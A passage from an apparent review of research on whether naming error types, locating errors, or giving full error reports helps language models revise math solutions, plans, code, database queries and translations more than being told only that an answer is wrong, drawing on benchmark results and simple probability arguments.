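In a better comparison, the model would be told in both conditions that there is an error. *MathClean* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for finding faulty questions and answers in mathematical training data. The 2026 version, renamed MathDebugger, adds a correction test that probably meets this requirement. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had to correct faulty items with and without being told the true error type. The table gives the percentage they corrected.

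| Type of error | DeepSeek-R1, no type | DeepSeek-R1, type | GPT-4o, no type | GPT-4o, type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: unrealistic | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| Question: contradictory | 55.7 | 57.8 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| Question: missing condition | 52.1 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 53.9 |
| Question: badly expressed | 90.2 | 91.6 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Answer: logic | 80.3 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Answer: computing | 71.2 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
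| Answer: badly expressed | 96.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

Naming the error type helped in every row of the table, but only by 0.5 to 4.7 points. Liang and colleagues found significant gains for only two of the seven types, missing conditions and computing errors. Every item in the correction task contained an error, so the models were presumably told that there was one even without the label, but the paper does not print the correction prompt.

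If a model already knows what type of error it made, naming the type helps little more than just saying the answer is wrong. For computing errors, naming the type led DeepSeek-R1 to correct only about 6% of the answers it would otherwise have failed to correct.

The largest gain was on faulty questions, which refinement loops normally treat as correct. For example, a question might ask for a rectangle's area but give only the ratio of its sides. Telling the model that a condition is missing almost tells it the fix, which is to add one. The label "logic error" is much vaguer, and it raised scores by only about 1.5 points.

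### Type or location?

A critic could also point to the faulty step without naming the type of error. This is often enough for the model to correct the error, as Tyen and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*.

Naming the type of error can also help a model locate it. On GSM8K, it raised the share of solutions in which GPT-3.5 found the first wrong step from 14.7% to 29.4%. GLM-4 rose from 64.0% to 74.4% and GPT-4 from 84.3% to 87.8%. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 45.9%, but this figure has the same problem as their figure for correction. The gain is 21% when comparing only prompts without examples.

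Whether the error type or the line number is more useful probably depends on the error. In the pens answer, "irrelevant information" practically identifies line 3, the only line that uses the brother's age. "Arithmetic error" could refer to any of the three lines, so a line number would save more work. A line number alone would be less useful for line 3, because a reviser that rechecks 31 − 9 = 22 will find that the subtraction is correct.

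Li and colleagues did not give models the number of the wrong step, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but they did cut off each solution after that step without telling the models why it ended there. Gemini Pro then corrected 48.3% of the GSM8K solutions, compared with 11.7% of the complete solutions without worked examples and 24.8% with them. The later steps may have made the wrong solution look more convincing. GPT-4 did about as well with the complete solutions as with the shortened ones.

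Outside an experiment, a critic has to locate the error on its own. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in 1,002 faulty student solutions to grade-school problems (VtG) and 2,077 faulty solutions to harder problems (the PRM800K test set). The best model, Google's tutoring model LearnLM-1.5-Pro, found the step in 54.9% of the VtG solutions and 42.5% of the PRM800K ones. When given a correct reference solution, it found 64.1% and 49.7%. Random guessing would have found 18% and 10%.

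A reference solution can be hard to match with the student's work because it often uses a different method or number of steps. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the reference to follow the student's method. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on VtG from 58.0% to 64.2%, and GPT-4o's on PRM800K from 43.7% to 49.4%. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving mathematics problems. Its score on VtG fell from 45.0% with no reference to 30.4% with the original and 19.1% with the rewritten one. When rewriting, it often left the student's mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the right answer.

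The models' mistakes also depended on the type of error. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to choose a step well after the misunderstanding. When a quantity was missing or unnecessary, they tended to choose a step slightly too early. Calculation errors showed no such pattern. Newer models may do better than these 2024 ones, but the results suggest that a critic can direct a reviser to a correct calculation whose inputs were already wrong.

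### How often do critics choose the right label?

The correction experiments supplied the true error type, but a critic has to work it out. When Li and colleagues tested this with EIC-Math, even GPT-4 named the right type for only about half of the solutions. On average, the models recognised 2.9% of missing steps. To notice a missing step, a critic has to compare the whole solution with what the problem requires, whereas it can check a calculation from a single line.

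The paper's counts for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, combined across several prompts, show which error types the model confused. In the table below, the middle column gives the share of each type that GPT-3.5 recognised, and the last column gives how often each label was right when GPT-3.5 used it. Both columns cover only solutions for which the model named a type.

| Type | Recognised | Label right when used |
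|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 53% | 13% |
| Wrong count | 40% | 33% |
| Wrong number from the question | 20% | 17% |
| Wrong number from an earlier step | 21% | 25% |
| Missing step | 1% | 40% (used only 10 times) |
| Invented fact | 70% | 78% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 73% | 56% |
| Wrong operator | 8% | 14% |
| Wrong formula | 34% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 applied the label "calculation error" to errors of every kind, including 38% of the missing steps. Models were also much less likely to recognise invented facts when that error type was listed last in the prompt.

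MathDebugger has only three error types for answers, and its prompts include the fact that the answer is wrong. Even so, the best model labelled only about 64% of the errors correctly. That is a modest result, since always choosing the most common type would be right 52% of the time. Trained annotators agreed well on the labels, which suggests that the categories are reasonably clear.

A newer model may be too lenient as a judge of error types. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (Yang and Li, 2026) describes a small pilot in which GPT-5 wrote 100 wrong answers, each meant to contain a given type of error. One of the researchers found that 18 did not match the requested type. Ten of these were among the 20 answers meant to show "structural blindness", a failure to see how the parts of a problem fit together. GPT-5, acting as the judge, found only eight mismatches,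 so it missed at least ten of the 18.

### When a fallible label still helps

A wrong label can be worse than none if it draws attention away from the real error. One MathClean question asks how many triangles have their corners on a 5-by-5 grid of points. The sample answer starts with the 2,300 ways to choose three points and subtracts those that lie on a straight line. It counts five rows, five columns and two diagonals, but misses the shorter diagonals and other sloping lines. It also adds 5 + 5 + 2 to get 10 lines, subtracts 10 sets of three points for each, and arrives at 2,200.

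Liang and colleagues label this a logic error because the faulty method comes before the mistake in the sum. That label gives a reviser reason to look for the missing lines. Subtracting all 152 sets of points gives the right answer, 2,148. A reviser told that there is a computing error might correct the sum to 12, subtract 120 and stop at 2,180.

Simple arithmetic shows how accurate the labels need to be. Suppose a model already knows that its answer is wrong. A right label raises its chance of correcting the answer by $G$ percentage points, and a wrong label lowers it by $L$ points. If the label is right with probability $p$, it helps on average when

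$pG > (1 - p)L$, or equivalently $p > \frac{L}{G + L}$

| Gain from a right label | Loss from a wrong label | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points | 1.8 points | above 50% |
| 1.8 points | 5.4 points | above 75% |
| 20 points | 5 points | above 20% |

Liang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.8 points from naming computing errors. If a critic's labels were right 64% of the time, and right labels brought that gain, labelling would help on average only if wrong labels caused a loss of less than 3.2 points. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured that loss, because they gave the models only true labels. The loss may be considerable when the prompt also defines the type. EIC-Math defines a calculation error as one in which the numbers and operators are right, so a reviser wrongly given that label and definition would be told to rule out the numbers and operators, when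 one of them may be the problem.

Some labels are also much more reliable than others, so average accuracy is not the best guide. GPT-3.5 was right 88% of the time when it labeled a mistake as a wrong formula and 13% of the time when it labeled one as a calculation error. A refinement loop could include the first label in its feedback and replace the second with a statement that the answer is wrong. These percentages depend on how common each error type is. EIC-Math has equal numbers of all nine types, and the "calculation error" label would be right more often if most mistakes were calculation errors.

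### Naming likely errors in advance

Error labels can also help before a model has written anything. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted by hand the errors from 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B had answered incorrectly, using 21 classes. The most common error was using a theorem that did not fit the problem, with 77 cases. Misreading figures or tables accounted for 69, wrong calculations for 61 and ignoring a condition for 53. Only 19 involved a misremembered theorem or formula.

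They turned eight of the classes into five questions for the model to consider as it worked, such as whether it had extracted every condition from the text. For comparison, they tried a general request to pay attention and a prompt with two broad checks, on logic and on understanding the problem. The table gives the average number of wrong answers over ten runs on 4,300 competition problems.

| Addition to the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-2-27B |
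|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,111 | 692 | 2,058 |
| "Pay particular attention" | 1,105 | 596 | 2,068 |
| Two broad checks | 1,102 | 474 | 2,067 |
| Five specific checks | 1,079 | 443 | 2,022 |

In one problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs and has one left over whether they go into boxes of 12 or 13. Llama answered 157, the smallest number above 1 that leaves one over in both cases, with the ordinary prompt and with the request to pay attention. With the specific checks, it ruled out 157 because it is below 200 and gave the right answer, 313.

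This experiment avoids the main problem with EIC-Math. The model sees the prompt before it answers, so the prompt cannot reveal that its answer is wrong. The specific checks did best with all three models, but they beat the broad ones by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Qwen improved the most, and the two broad checks produced nearly 90% of its improvement. Some of the specific checks' advantage may come from having five checks instead of two. The error classes came from errors on the same problem set as the test, so the checks may fit the test unusually well.

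### Typed feedback for agents

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, so an early mistake can cause many later ones. In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort agents' errors by the part of the process that failed: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. Their method, AgentDebug, looks for the error that caused the failure and gives the agent corrective feedback before it tries again. This raised success rates by up to 26% in relative terms on household tasks, online shopping and general research questions.

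Naming the type of error could help more in an agent task than in a short calculation. If an agent forgets where it saw a mug and then searches the wrong rooms, each search is reasonable given what it remembers. Feedback on the last search would not help much, but the label "memory error" might prompt the agent to check its earlier observations. However, AgentDebug also gives the agent the location of the error and advice on how to fix it, so its results do not show how much naming the type helps on its own.

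## Does a detailed error report beat being told only that the answer is wrong?

A label such as "calculation error" adds little once a model knows that its answer is wrong. A full report can add more because it also locates each error and identifies the rule the answer breaks. The strongest evidence that even a full report hardly helps comes from a group at Arizona State University, which tested GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 on puzzles that a short program can check.

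### GPT-4 with a perfect checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in a refinement loop with a sound verifier, here a program that accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones. The loop stopped once the verifier accepted an answer. This setup resembles the oracle setting but is more realistic, because the program can check an answer without being given the solution.

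There were four tasks, with 100 problems each:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- **Graph colouring:** give each point in a network one of a few colours, so that no two linked points share a colour.
- **Blocksworld:** list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of puzzle with unrelated words, such as "succumb" and "pain", in place of the usual names for actions and conditions.

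GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds. After a wrong answer, it saw all its earlier attempts and one of three kinds of feedback: a bare verdict that the answer was wrong, a report of the first error, or a report of every error. The researchers compared this with resampling, which meant asking the same question again without feedback or earlier attempts until the verifier accepted an answer or the tries ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

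| Task | First answer | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 resamples | 25 resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues found "very little difference" between the three levels of feedback. They attribute most of the improvement to having enough guesses and a sound verifier to pick out the right one. On three of the four tasks, 25 resamples beat every kind of feedback. Resampling also uses fewer tokens per try, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

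When GPT-4 verified its own colourings, the score fell from 16% to 2%. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier paper on graph colouring, makes an even stronger case against detailed reports. GPT-4 criticised its own answers, often falsely, but a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The score was 40%, about the same as with accurate reports. The paper concludes that "blindfolded guessing does just as well as careful, crafted feedback".

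GPT-4 did act on the reports. When the feedback correctly identified two linked points that shared a colour, GPT-4 gave them different colours 94% of the time. It was just as likely to change the colouring when the researchers falsely claimed that a correctly coloured pair was wrong.

### How far the results go

With only 100 problems per task, most of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. If two equally good methods each solve about 40% of the problems, their scores can differ by ten points by chance, although testing both on the same problems makes such a gap somewhat less likely. The graph-colouring scores of 38%, 37% and 34% are therefore no evidence that detail does harm. They are also only weak evidence that detail makes no difference, since the test could easily have missed a real benefit of five points.

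The results on Blocksworld contradict the general conclusion. Reporting the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, a gain far too large to be due to chance. The score was also 15 points higher than with 25 resamples, so extra guesses cannot explain the gain.

The group had seen a smaller gap before. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 50 Blocksworld problems with the same three levels of feedback:

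| Feedback | Problems solved | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 37 of 50 (74%) | 5.38 |
| First error | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.18 |
| All errors | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.42 |

They concluded that detail had minimal influence. The difference of six problems could be chance, but the larger study found a difference in the same direction, and GPT-4 also needed fewer steps with the detailed reports. When models were told only that the answer was wrong, the score was 74% here and 60% in the larger study, which shows how much scores can vary between small experiments.

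The reports in Mystery Blocksworld have the same logical content as in ordinary Blocksworld, but the scores were 10%, 8% and 6%. GPT-4 apparently benefited only from reports that described a familiar situation. If a report explains that a block can't move because another is on top of it, the obvious remedy is to move the upper block first. A report that "succumb" requires "pain" suggests no obvious remedy. However, GPT-4 solved so few Mystery Blocksworld problems by any method that a small benefit would have been hard to see.

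### What more guesses can achieve

If every problem is equally hard, and a model has probability $p$ of solving it on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$

GPT-4's first answer was correct for 16% of the graphs. At that rate, 15 tries should have solved

$1 - 0.84^{15} \approx 0.93$

or 93% of them. In fact they solved 40%. The likely reason is that some graphs were much easier than others. For example, suppose GPT-4 had a 40% chance per try on two graphs out of five and no chance on the rest. Its first answers would be right 16% of the time, and 15 tries would solve practically all the easy graphs and none of the others, which gives 40%.

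Resampling may also have made each try less reliable, because it needs randomness to produce different answers, and GPT-4 wrote its first answers with almost none. If all the graphs were equally hard, the success rate would have to fall to about 3% per try to explain the 40%. Another ten tries should then have solved about 17 more graphs, but they solved only four, so differences in difficulty seem to be a large part of the explanation. The extra tries also solved only four more problems in Blocksworld, but in Game of 24 they solved 14 more puzzles, about as many as expected if all the puzzles were equally hard.

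In the example with two groups of graphs, a fresh try has a 16% chance of success at the start, 11% after one failure and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the graph is a hard one. Resampling therefore works well at first but then stops being useful, and an error report has the most room to help on the problems still unsolved. The reports did not help GPT-4 solve these remaining problems in graph colouring, but they apparently did in Blocksworld.

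### A model that guesses and critics that check

The Arizona group recommends using language models mainly to propose ideas and having other programs check them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this design LLM-Modulo. A model proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct, for instance whether it keeps to a budget or a timetable. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style and preferences. A controller combines their comments into one message for the model's next attempt.

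Like MAF, the design uses several critics, but it provides a stronger guarantee. The system returns a plan as valid only if every hard critic accepts it, so the plan's correctness doesn't depend on the language model, provided that those critics are sound and cover all the requirements. The model still determines whether the system finds a plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues allow feedback ranging from "No, try again" to a list of all errors, and critics that suggest an alternative. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) had already tested a simple version, in which GPT-4 received error reports from VAL, a program that checks plans. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems about transporting goods, but only about 10% of those in Mystery Blocksworld.

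In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) applied the design to everyday scheduling, allowing up to ten rounds. GPT-4o's score on planning trips between cities rose from 3.4% to 40.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 39.4% to 47.0%. These figures compare the loop with a single answer, so they don't show what resampling would have achieved.

The study did vary the feedback for one task, which was to find a meeting time that suited everyone. GPT-4o-mini consistently did better with a report of every conflict than when told only that the time didn't work. Reporting only the first conflict worked about as well as reporting all of them. This is a second case, from the same research group, in which a detailed report worked better than saying only that the answer was wrong.

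GPT-4o-mini also did better when Gundawar and colleagues asked it for several possible times in each round. It found a suitable time for 87.4% of the problems, compared with 61.6% with the ordinary loop.

### When a report should help

Detail should help when it rules out more answers than the one the model proposed, as in the meeting task. Suppose a one-hour meeting has to take place between 9:00 and 17:00 and can start on the hour or half-hour, which gives 15 possible starting times. If the model proposes 10:30 and is told only that this is wrong, it can rule out only that time. If it is told that Anna is busy from 10:00 to 12:00, it can rule out the five starting times from 9:30 to 11:30.

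In Game of 24, an error report rules out much less. If the model answers 1 + 1 + 4 + 6, the report gives the total as 12. That excludes one expression and gives little idea of what to try next, so it is unsurprising that the model solved only two more puzzles with the report than when told only that its answer was wrong.

However, feedback can rule out many answers and still not help a model. The sample graph in the 2023 paper has 14 points and three colours, which allows about 4.8 million colourings, 3,456 of them correct. Being told only that a colouring is wrong rules out that one colouring, while being told that two linked points have the same colour rules out a third of all colourings. Reports of this second kind still did not help GPT-4.

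One reason may be that the prompt already listed every link. GPT-4 had the rule for each pair but had difficulty satisfying all the rules at once. Changing one point's colour to fix a conflict can easily create another with one of its neighbours. In Blocksworld, inserting a missing move often leaves the earlier part of the plan intact, so the model can build on it.

Detail should also help when an answer contains several errors that the reviser can fix independently. The pens answer contains a wrong multiplication and also subtracts the brother's age. If the reviser corrects only the multiplication, it is again told only that the answer is wrong, and it may undo the correction. A report that lists the remaining errors would show that only the subtraction still needs fixing.

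The advantage of a detailed report grows quickly with the number of errors. Suppose a reviser has a 50% chance of fixing each error in any round. If it is told only that the answer is wrong, it starts again each round and has to fix all $n$ errors at once. Its chance of doing so is $0.5^n$ per round, so it needs $2^n$ rounds on average. A reviser with a detailed report can keep the repairs that worked and retry only the rest.

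| Errors in the answer | Average rounds with a verdict | Average rounds with a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.8 |

This calculation leaves out any help the report gives with the repair, and it assumes that one repair never spoils another. That assumption fails in graph colouring. Its failure may also explain why reporting all errors in Blocksworld was no better than reporting only the first, since the first faulty move can make every later error in the plan irrelevant.

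A program can also act on the error report in place of the model. In a travel-planning task, Gundawar and colleagues deleted hotels from the prompt after a critic rejected them, so the model could not choose them again. A hotel might be rejected, for example, because it required a seven-night stay when the traveller wanted five. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed.

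### Database queries and generated graphs

In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation*, the study of database queries, GPT-4o revised its queries using one of three kinds of feedback. Coarse feedback marked a query right or wrong, with at most a rough indication of where the problem was. Granular feedback gave the type and location of an error, such as an incorrect join between two tables. "Epistemic-only" feedback corrected the model's assumptions about the question and the database without pointing to exact parts of the query. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result on the BIRD and Spider benchmarks.

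| Feedback | Spider | Average rounds on Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 90.7 | 2.3 | 61.0 |
| Epistemic-only | 92.5 | 2.6 | 64.7 |
| Granular | 93.8 | 3.1 | 65.2 |

Detailed error reports raised scores by 4.2 points more on BIRD and 3.1 more on Spider than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. The Spider test has 1,034 questions, so the difference there is about 32 questions and unlikely to be due to chance. Scores before revision were 54.6 on BIRD and 81.7 on Spider. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong produced 60% of the gain from detailed reports on BIRD and 74% on Spider.

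Some of the remaining gain may come from extra attempts and more targeted retries rather than from the wording of the feedback. Granular feedback led to more rounds, and therefore more attempts. It also identified which stage to repeat, such as choosing the tables or setting the conditions, so the program didn't have to redo the others. The experiment had no resampling condition to separate these effects.

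Another test in the same paper suggests that knowing whether the query is right matters more than the diagnosis. Removing the critic that diagnosed errors lowered accuracy on BIRD by 3.6 points, while removing the check on whether a query answered the question lowered it by 7.0 points. This check used a language model, so unlike VAL it could make mistakes.

*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar proportions in graph generation. It asked models to produce networks that met a description, such as 15 points, 22 links and at least two links at every point, and a program checked each requirement. Over three rounds, the most detailed feedback raised GPT-4o-mini's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.061. A pass-or-fail signal alone raised it by 0.046, or 75% of that gain, and each of two further levels of detail added about 0.008.

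Wei and colleagues conclude that the richness of feedback matters more than the number of rounds, but in their results most of the benefit came from the least informative signal. Asking again without a verifier gave almost no improvement, so having a reliable check at all made the most difference. They treat changes above 0.005 as meaningful, but they did not base that threshold on repeated runs, so the two smaller gains are uncertain.

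In *VerifiAgent* (2025), the value of detailed feedback depended on how the model used it. When the model wrote a new solution with the feedback as a warning, adding the reason for the error to the verdict raised accuracy on each of three test sets, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. Also adding a suggested fix made little further difference and lowered one score by 1.5 points. When the model instead edited its old solution, more detail helped in mathematics, but simpler feedback worked better for logic and common sense.

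### Repair the program or write a new one?

For computer programs, a fair comparison has to count repair attempts, because a model that makes ten attempts to fix one program could have written ten new ones instead. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When a program failed its tests, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repair. The researchers compared the result with generating the same total number of programs without repair.

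On APPS, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 did slightly better by repairing programs than by writing new ones, but only if it started with enough different programs. Ten first attempts with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs, while two first attempts with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the rate of 22 fresh programs. More first attempts make it more likely that one is close to a working solution, whereas repeated repairs may keep building on a bad idea.

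For GPT-4, repair beat resampling by at most about 8% in relative terms at any setting. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS as a whole, though on the hardest problems repair beat resampling by up to 34%. This makes sense, since an error report can help more when a fresh attempt will probably fail. These comparisons count programs and leave out the text of the explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they counted all the text the models produced.

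The researchers suspected that the models' explanations of their errors were the weak point, so they replaced them with explanations from a stronger model, GPT-4. Both Code Llama and GPT-3.5 then did better with repair than with resampling at every budget. This doesn't show that repair is the best use of GPT-4, because a user with access to it could ask it to write the program instead.

They also asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. For each program, the programmers wrote two explanations and GPT-4 wrote two. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs using each explanation. The table gives the percentage of repairs that worked.

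| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Both sets of explanations were specific, but GPT-4's were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with seven of 80 for the programmers. The programmers were also more likely to suggest a large change of approach, and they expressed uncertainty in seven cases, while GPT-4 never did. The study didn't test telling the model only that its answer was wrong, so it can't show whether GPT-4's explanations were better than none. In the FeedbackEval experiment, comments that a model wrote without access to the solution did worse than feedback saying only that the answer was wrong.

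The best amount of detail may also vary from problem to problem. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) tested four levels of detail, from a bare verdict to a debugger's output. With the best single level, Llama 3.1 70B solved 29.5% of problems within three turns. Choosing the best level for each problem after seeing the results raised this to 33.6%. That figure is an upper limit, because taking the highest of four scores for each problem includes some lucky results.

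### Newer models

GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may make better use of an error report. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with two models that do not reason at length before answering. The reasoning models kept improving over several rounds of feedback from running their code, while the others often stopped improving after one or two. The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps a model interpret feedback. But reasoning models might also gain more from repeated attempts without feedback, and only a resampling condition could rule that out.

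The same limitation affects a result from *MathConstruct* (2025), a set of problems that require building a mathematical object with given properties. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 60.5% with feedback only on the format of its answer, and 66.9% when it also received detailed reports from a correct verifier. The reports contained a verdict as well as details, so a bare verdict might have produced much of the gain.

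Repeated guesses from a cheap model can also compete with a better model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, GPT-4o-mini worked in a loop with a sound verifier for up to 50 rounds. The loop solved 97% of one set of problems for a total of $2.48 and outperformed a much more expensive o1 model.

The largest gains with current models appear in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), in which models had to prove whether two programs do the same thing. A proof checker and an automatic solver reported the faults in each failed proof, and the model then revised the whole proof. Across all models, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7%.

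| Model | First response | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| Luna | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM | 53.0% | 79.5% |

Models were most successful at correcting proofs that reached the required conclusion but contained an invalid step, fixing 125 of 159. This is consistent with reports working best on local faults, but these proofs were also the closest to being right.

The 43-point gain compares Opus's first response with its final proof after revision, so it includes the benefit of extra attempts. If every task were equally hard, five independent attempts at Opus's initial success rate would be enough to reach 98%. The graph-colouring results suggest that real attempts would fall short of that, perhaps by a lot, but measuring how much of the gain came from the reports would require resampling with the same proof checker.

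## Do detailed error notes improve translations and long answers?

No program can verify that a translation or a long explanation is right in the way that a proof checker can verify a proof. A refinement loop therefore has no verified answer at which to stop, and a reviser can always find something to change. Researchers compare the average quality of the revised texts, usually with automatic measures, instead of counting solved problems.

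| Measure | How it scores a text |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Overlap of short word sequences with a human translation |
| COMET | A model trained on human ratings compares the source, the translation and a human translation |
| COMETKiwi | Like COMET, but without a human translation |
| xCOMET | A relative of COMET that also marks errors and can work without a human translation |
| MetricX | Another trained model, made by Google |
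| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words, in order, shared with a reference answer |
| TIGERScore | A trained model lists errors and adds up their severity, without a reference |

These scores are only estimates of quality. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that measures built on large language models ranked translation systems best, but that simpler comparisons with a human translation did better for single passages. Current measures can also give high scores to fluent text that has little to do with the source.

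### Human error notes for a small model

Ki and Carpuat tried their three kinds of feedback (a generic request, a score and MQM-style error notes) with LLaMA-2, on 1,000 faulty translations for each of three language pairs. These are COMET scores, from 0 to 1, for the version with seven billion parameters:

| Feedback | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
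| Original translation | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Generic request | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Human error notes | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Generic request, ten worked examples | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Human error notes, ten worked examples | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Generic request, after fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human error notes, after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Without worked examples, the generic request did slightly better than the notes in all three language pairs. With ten examples, the two did about equally well. A score out of 100 gave no consistent advantage either.

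Notes from xCOMET led to higher scores than human notes, though the two seldom marked the same words. Without examples, English-to-German translations reached a COMET score of 0.80 with xCOMET's notes and 0.75 with human notes. This gap may reflect the measure more than the quality of the notes. xCOMET is closely related to COMET and, in the paper's sample annotations, had access to a human translation, so it may mark the words that lower a COMET score.

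Ki and Carpuat then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on faulty translations paired with feedback and better versions. The detailed notes now scored clearly higher than the generic request, with 0.79 against 0.74 for English to German. Ki and Carpuat conclude that fine-tuning helps a model use detailed feedback.

However, part of this lead comes from a weak baseline. For English to German, the generic request scored 0.78 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. Compared with the best result for a generic request by any method, the fine-tuned model with notes leads by 0.03 for Chinese to English and 0.01 for English to Russian, and has no lead for English to German.

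Bilingual judges mostly agreed that the fine-tuned model's revisions were better than the original translations and had fixed the marked errors. They were less convinced by the Russian translations, leaning towards disagreement in about 40 of 150 ratings. They did not rate revisions made with a generic request, so their ratings don't measure how much the error notes contributed.

Some judges said the revisions read more naturally, and the model often changed much more than the marked words, so the notes may have worked partly as a signal to rewrite the sentence. This is consistent with a small test on 200 translations per language pair, in which telling the model only how severe the error was worked as well as, or better than, also giving its type and location.

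*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work that also found error types unnecessary for correcting translations, since marked words and a severity rating were enough.

### Deciding what to revise

All the translations in that main experiment contained errors. In ordinary use, many translations have none, and asking a model to improve them can lead to unnecessary changes. When Ki and Carpuat had LLaMA-2 revise 200 translations that human annotators had judged free of errors, the scores fell slightly. Detailed feedback and the larger, 13-billion-parameter model led to the least over-editing.

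In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) used a critic that also decides whether a text needs revision. They trained a version of PaLM-2, a Google model, to list the location, type and severity of each error. The training data included human annotations of about 35,000 English-to-German translations and 2,853 long answers.

Its notes were inaccurate. For English to German, 28% of the characters it marked were in errors that humans had also marked, and it found 21% of the characters in those errors. Both figures were about 30% for Chinese to English. Yet replacing its notes with human ones improved the revised translations by only 0.2 to 0.3 MetricX points on average.

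Finding the exact words that contain an error is still difficult. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best systems in the 2025 evaluation scored 9–13% on a measure that combines these two percentages. Human annotators scored 47%, so even people often disagree about where an error begins and ends.

Xu and colleagues compared their notes with three coarser kinds of feedback: a request to improve every text, a score from the same critic, and a statement that the text contained errors, which is the closest of the three to a bare verdict. Except when asked to improve every text, the model revised a text only if the critic found errors.

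The 2,037 English-to-German translations from 2022 had an average MetricX score of 83.1. The request to improve every text lowered this to 78.9, while the verdict raised it to 83.3 and the detailed notes raised it to 83.5. Almost all the difference between these methods came from knowing which translations to leave alone. The request slightly improved the 465 translations in which the critic had found errors, so the rest must have lost about 5.5 points each on average.

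The level of detail in the notes matters more among the texts that the critic marked as faulty than across all texts. The translation columns give MetricX scores, and the other two give ROUGE-L scores. All results are for a single revision.

| Feedback | Chinese to English, 2022 | English to German, 2022 | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 66.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
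| "Improve" | 67.7 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| Score | 67.5 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Verdict | 67.6 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
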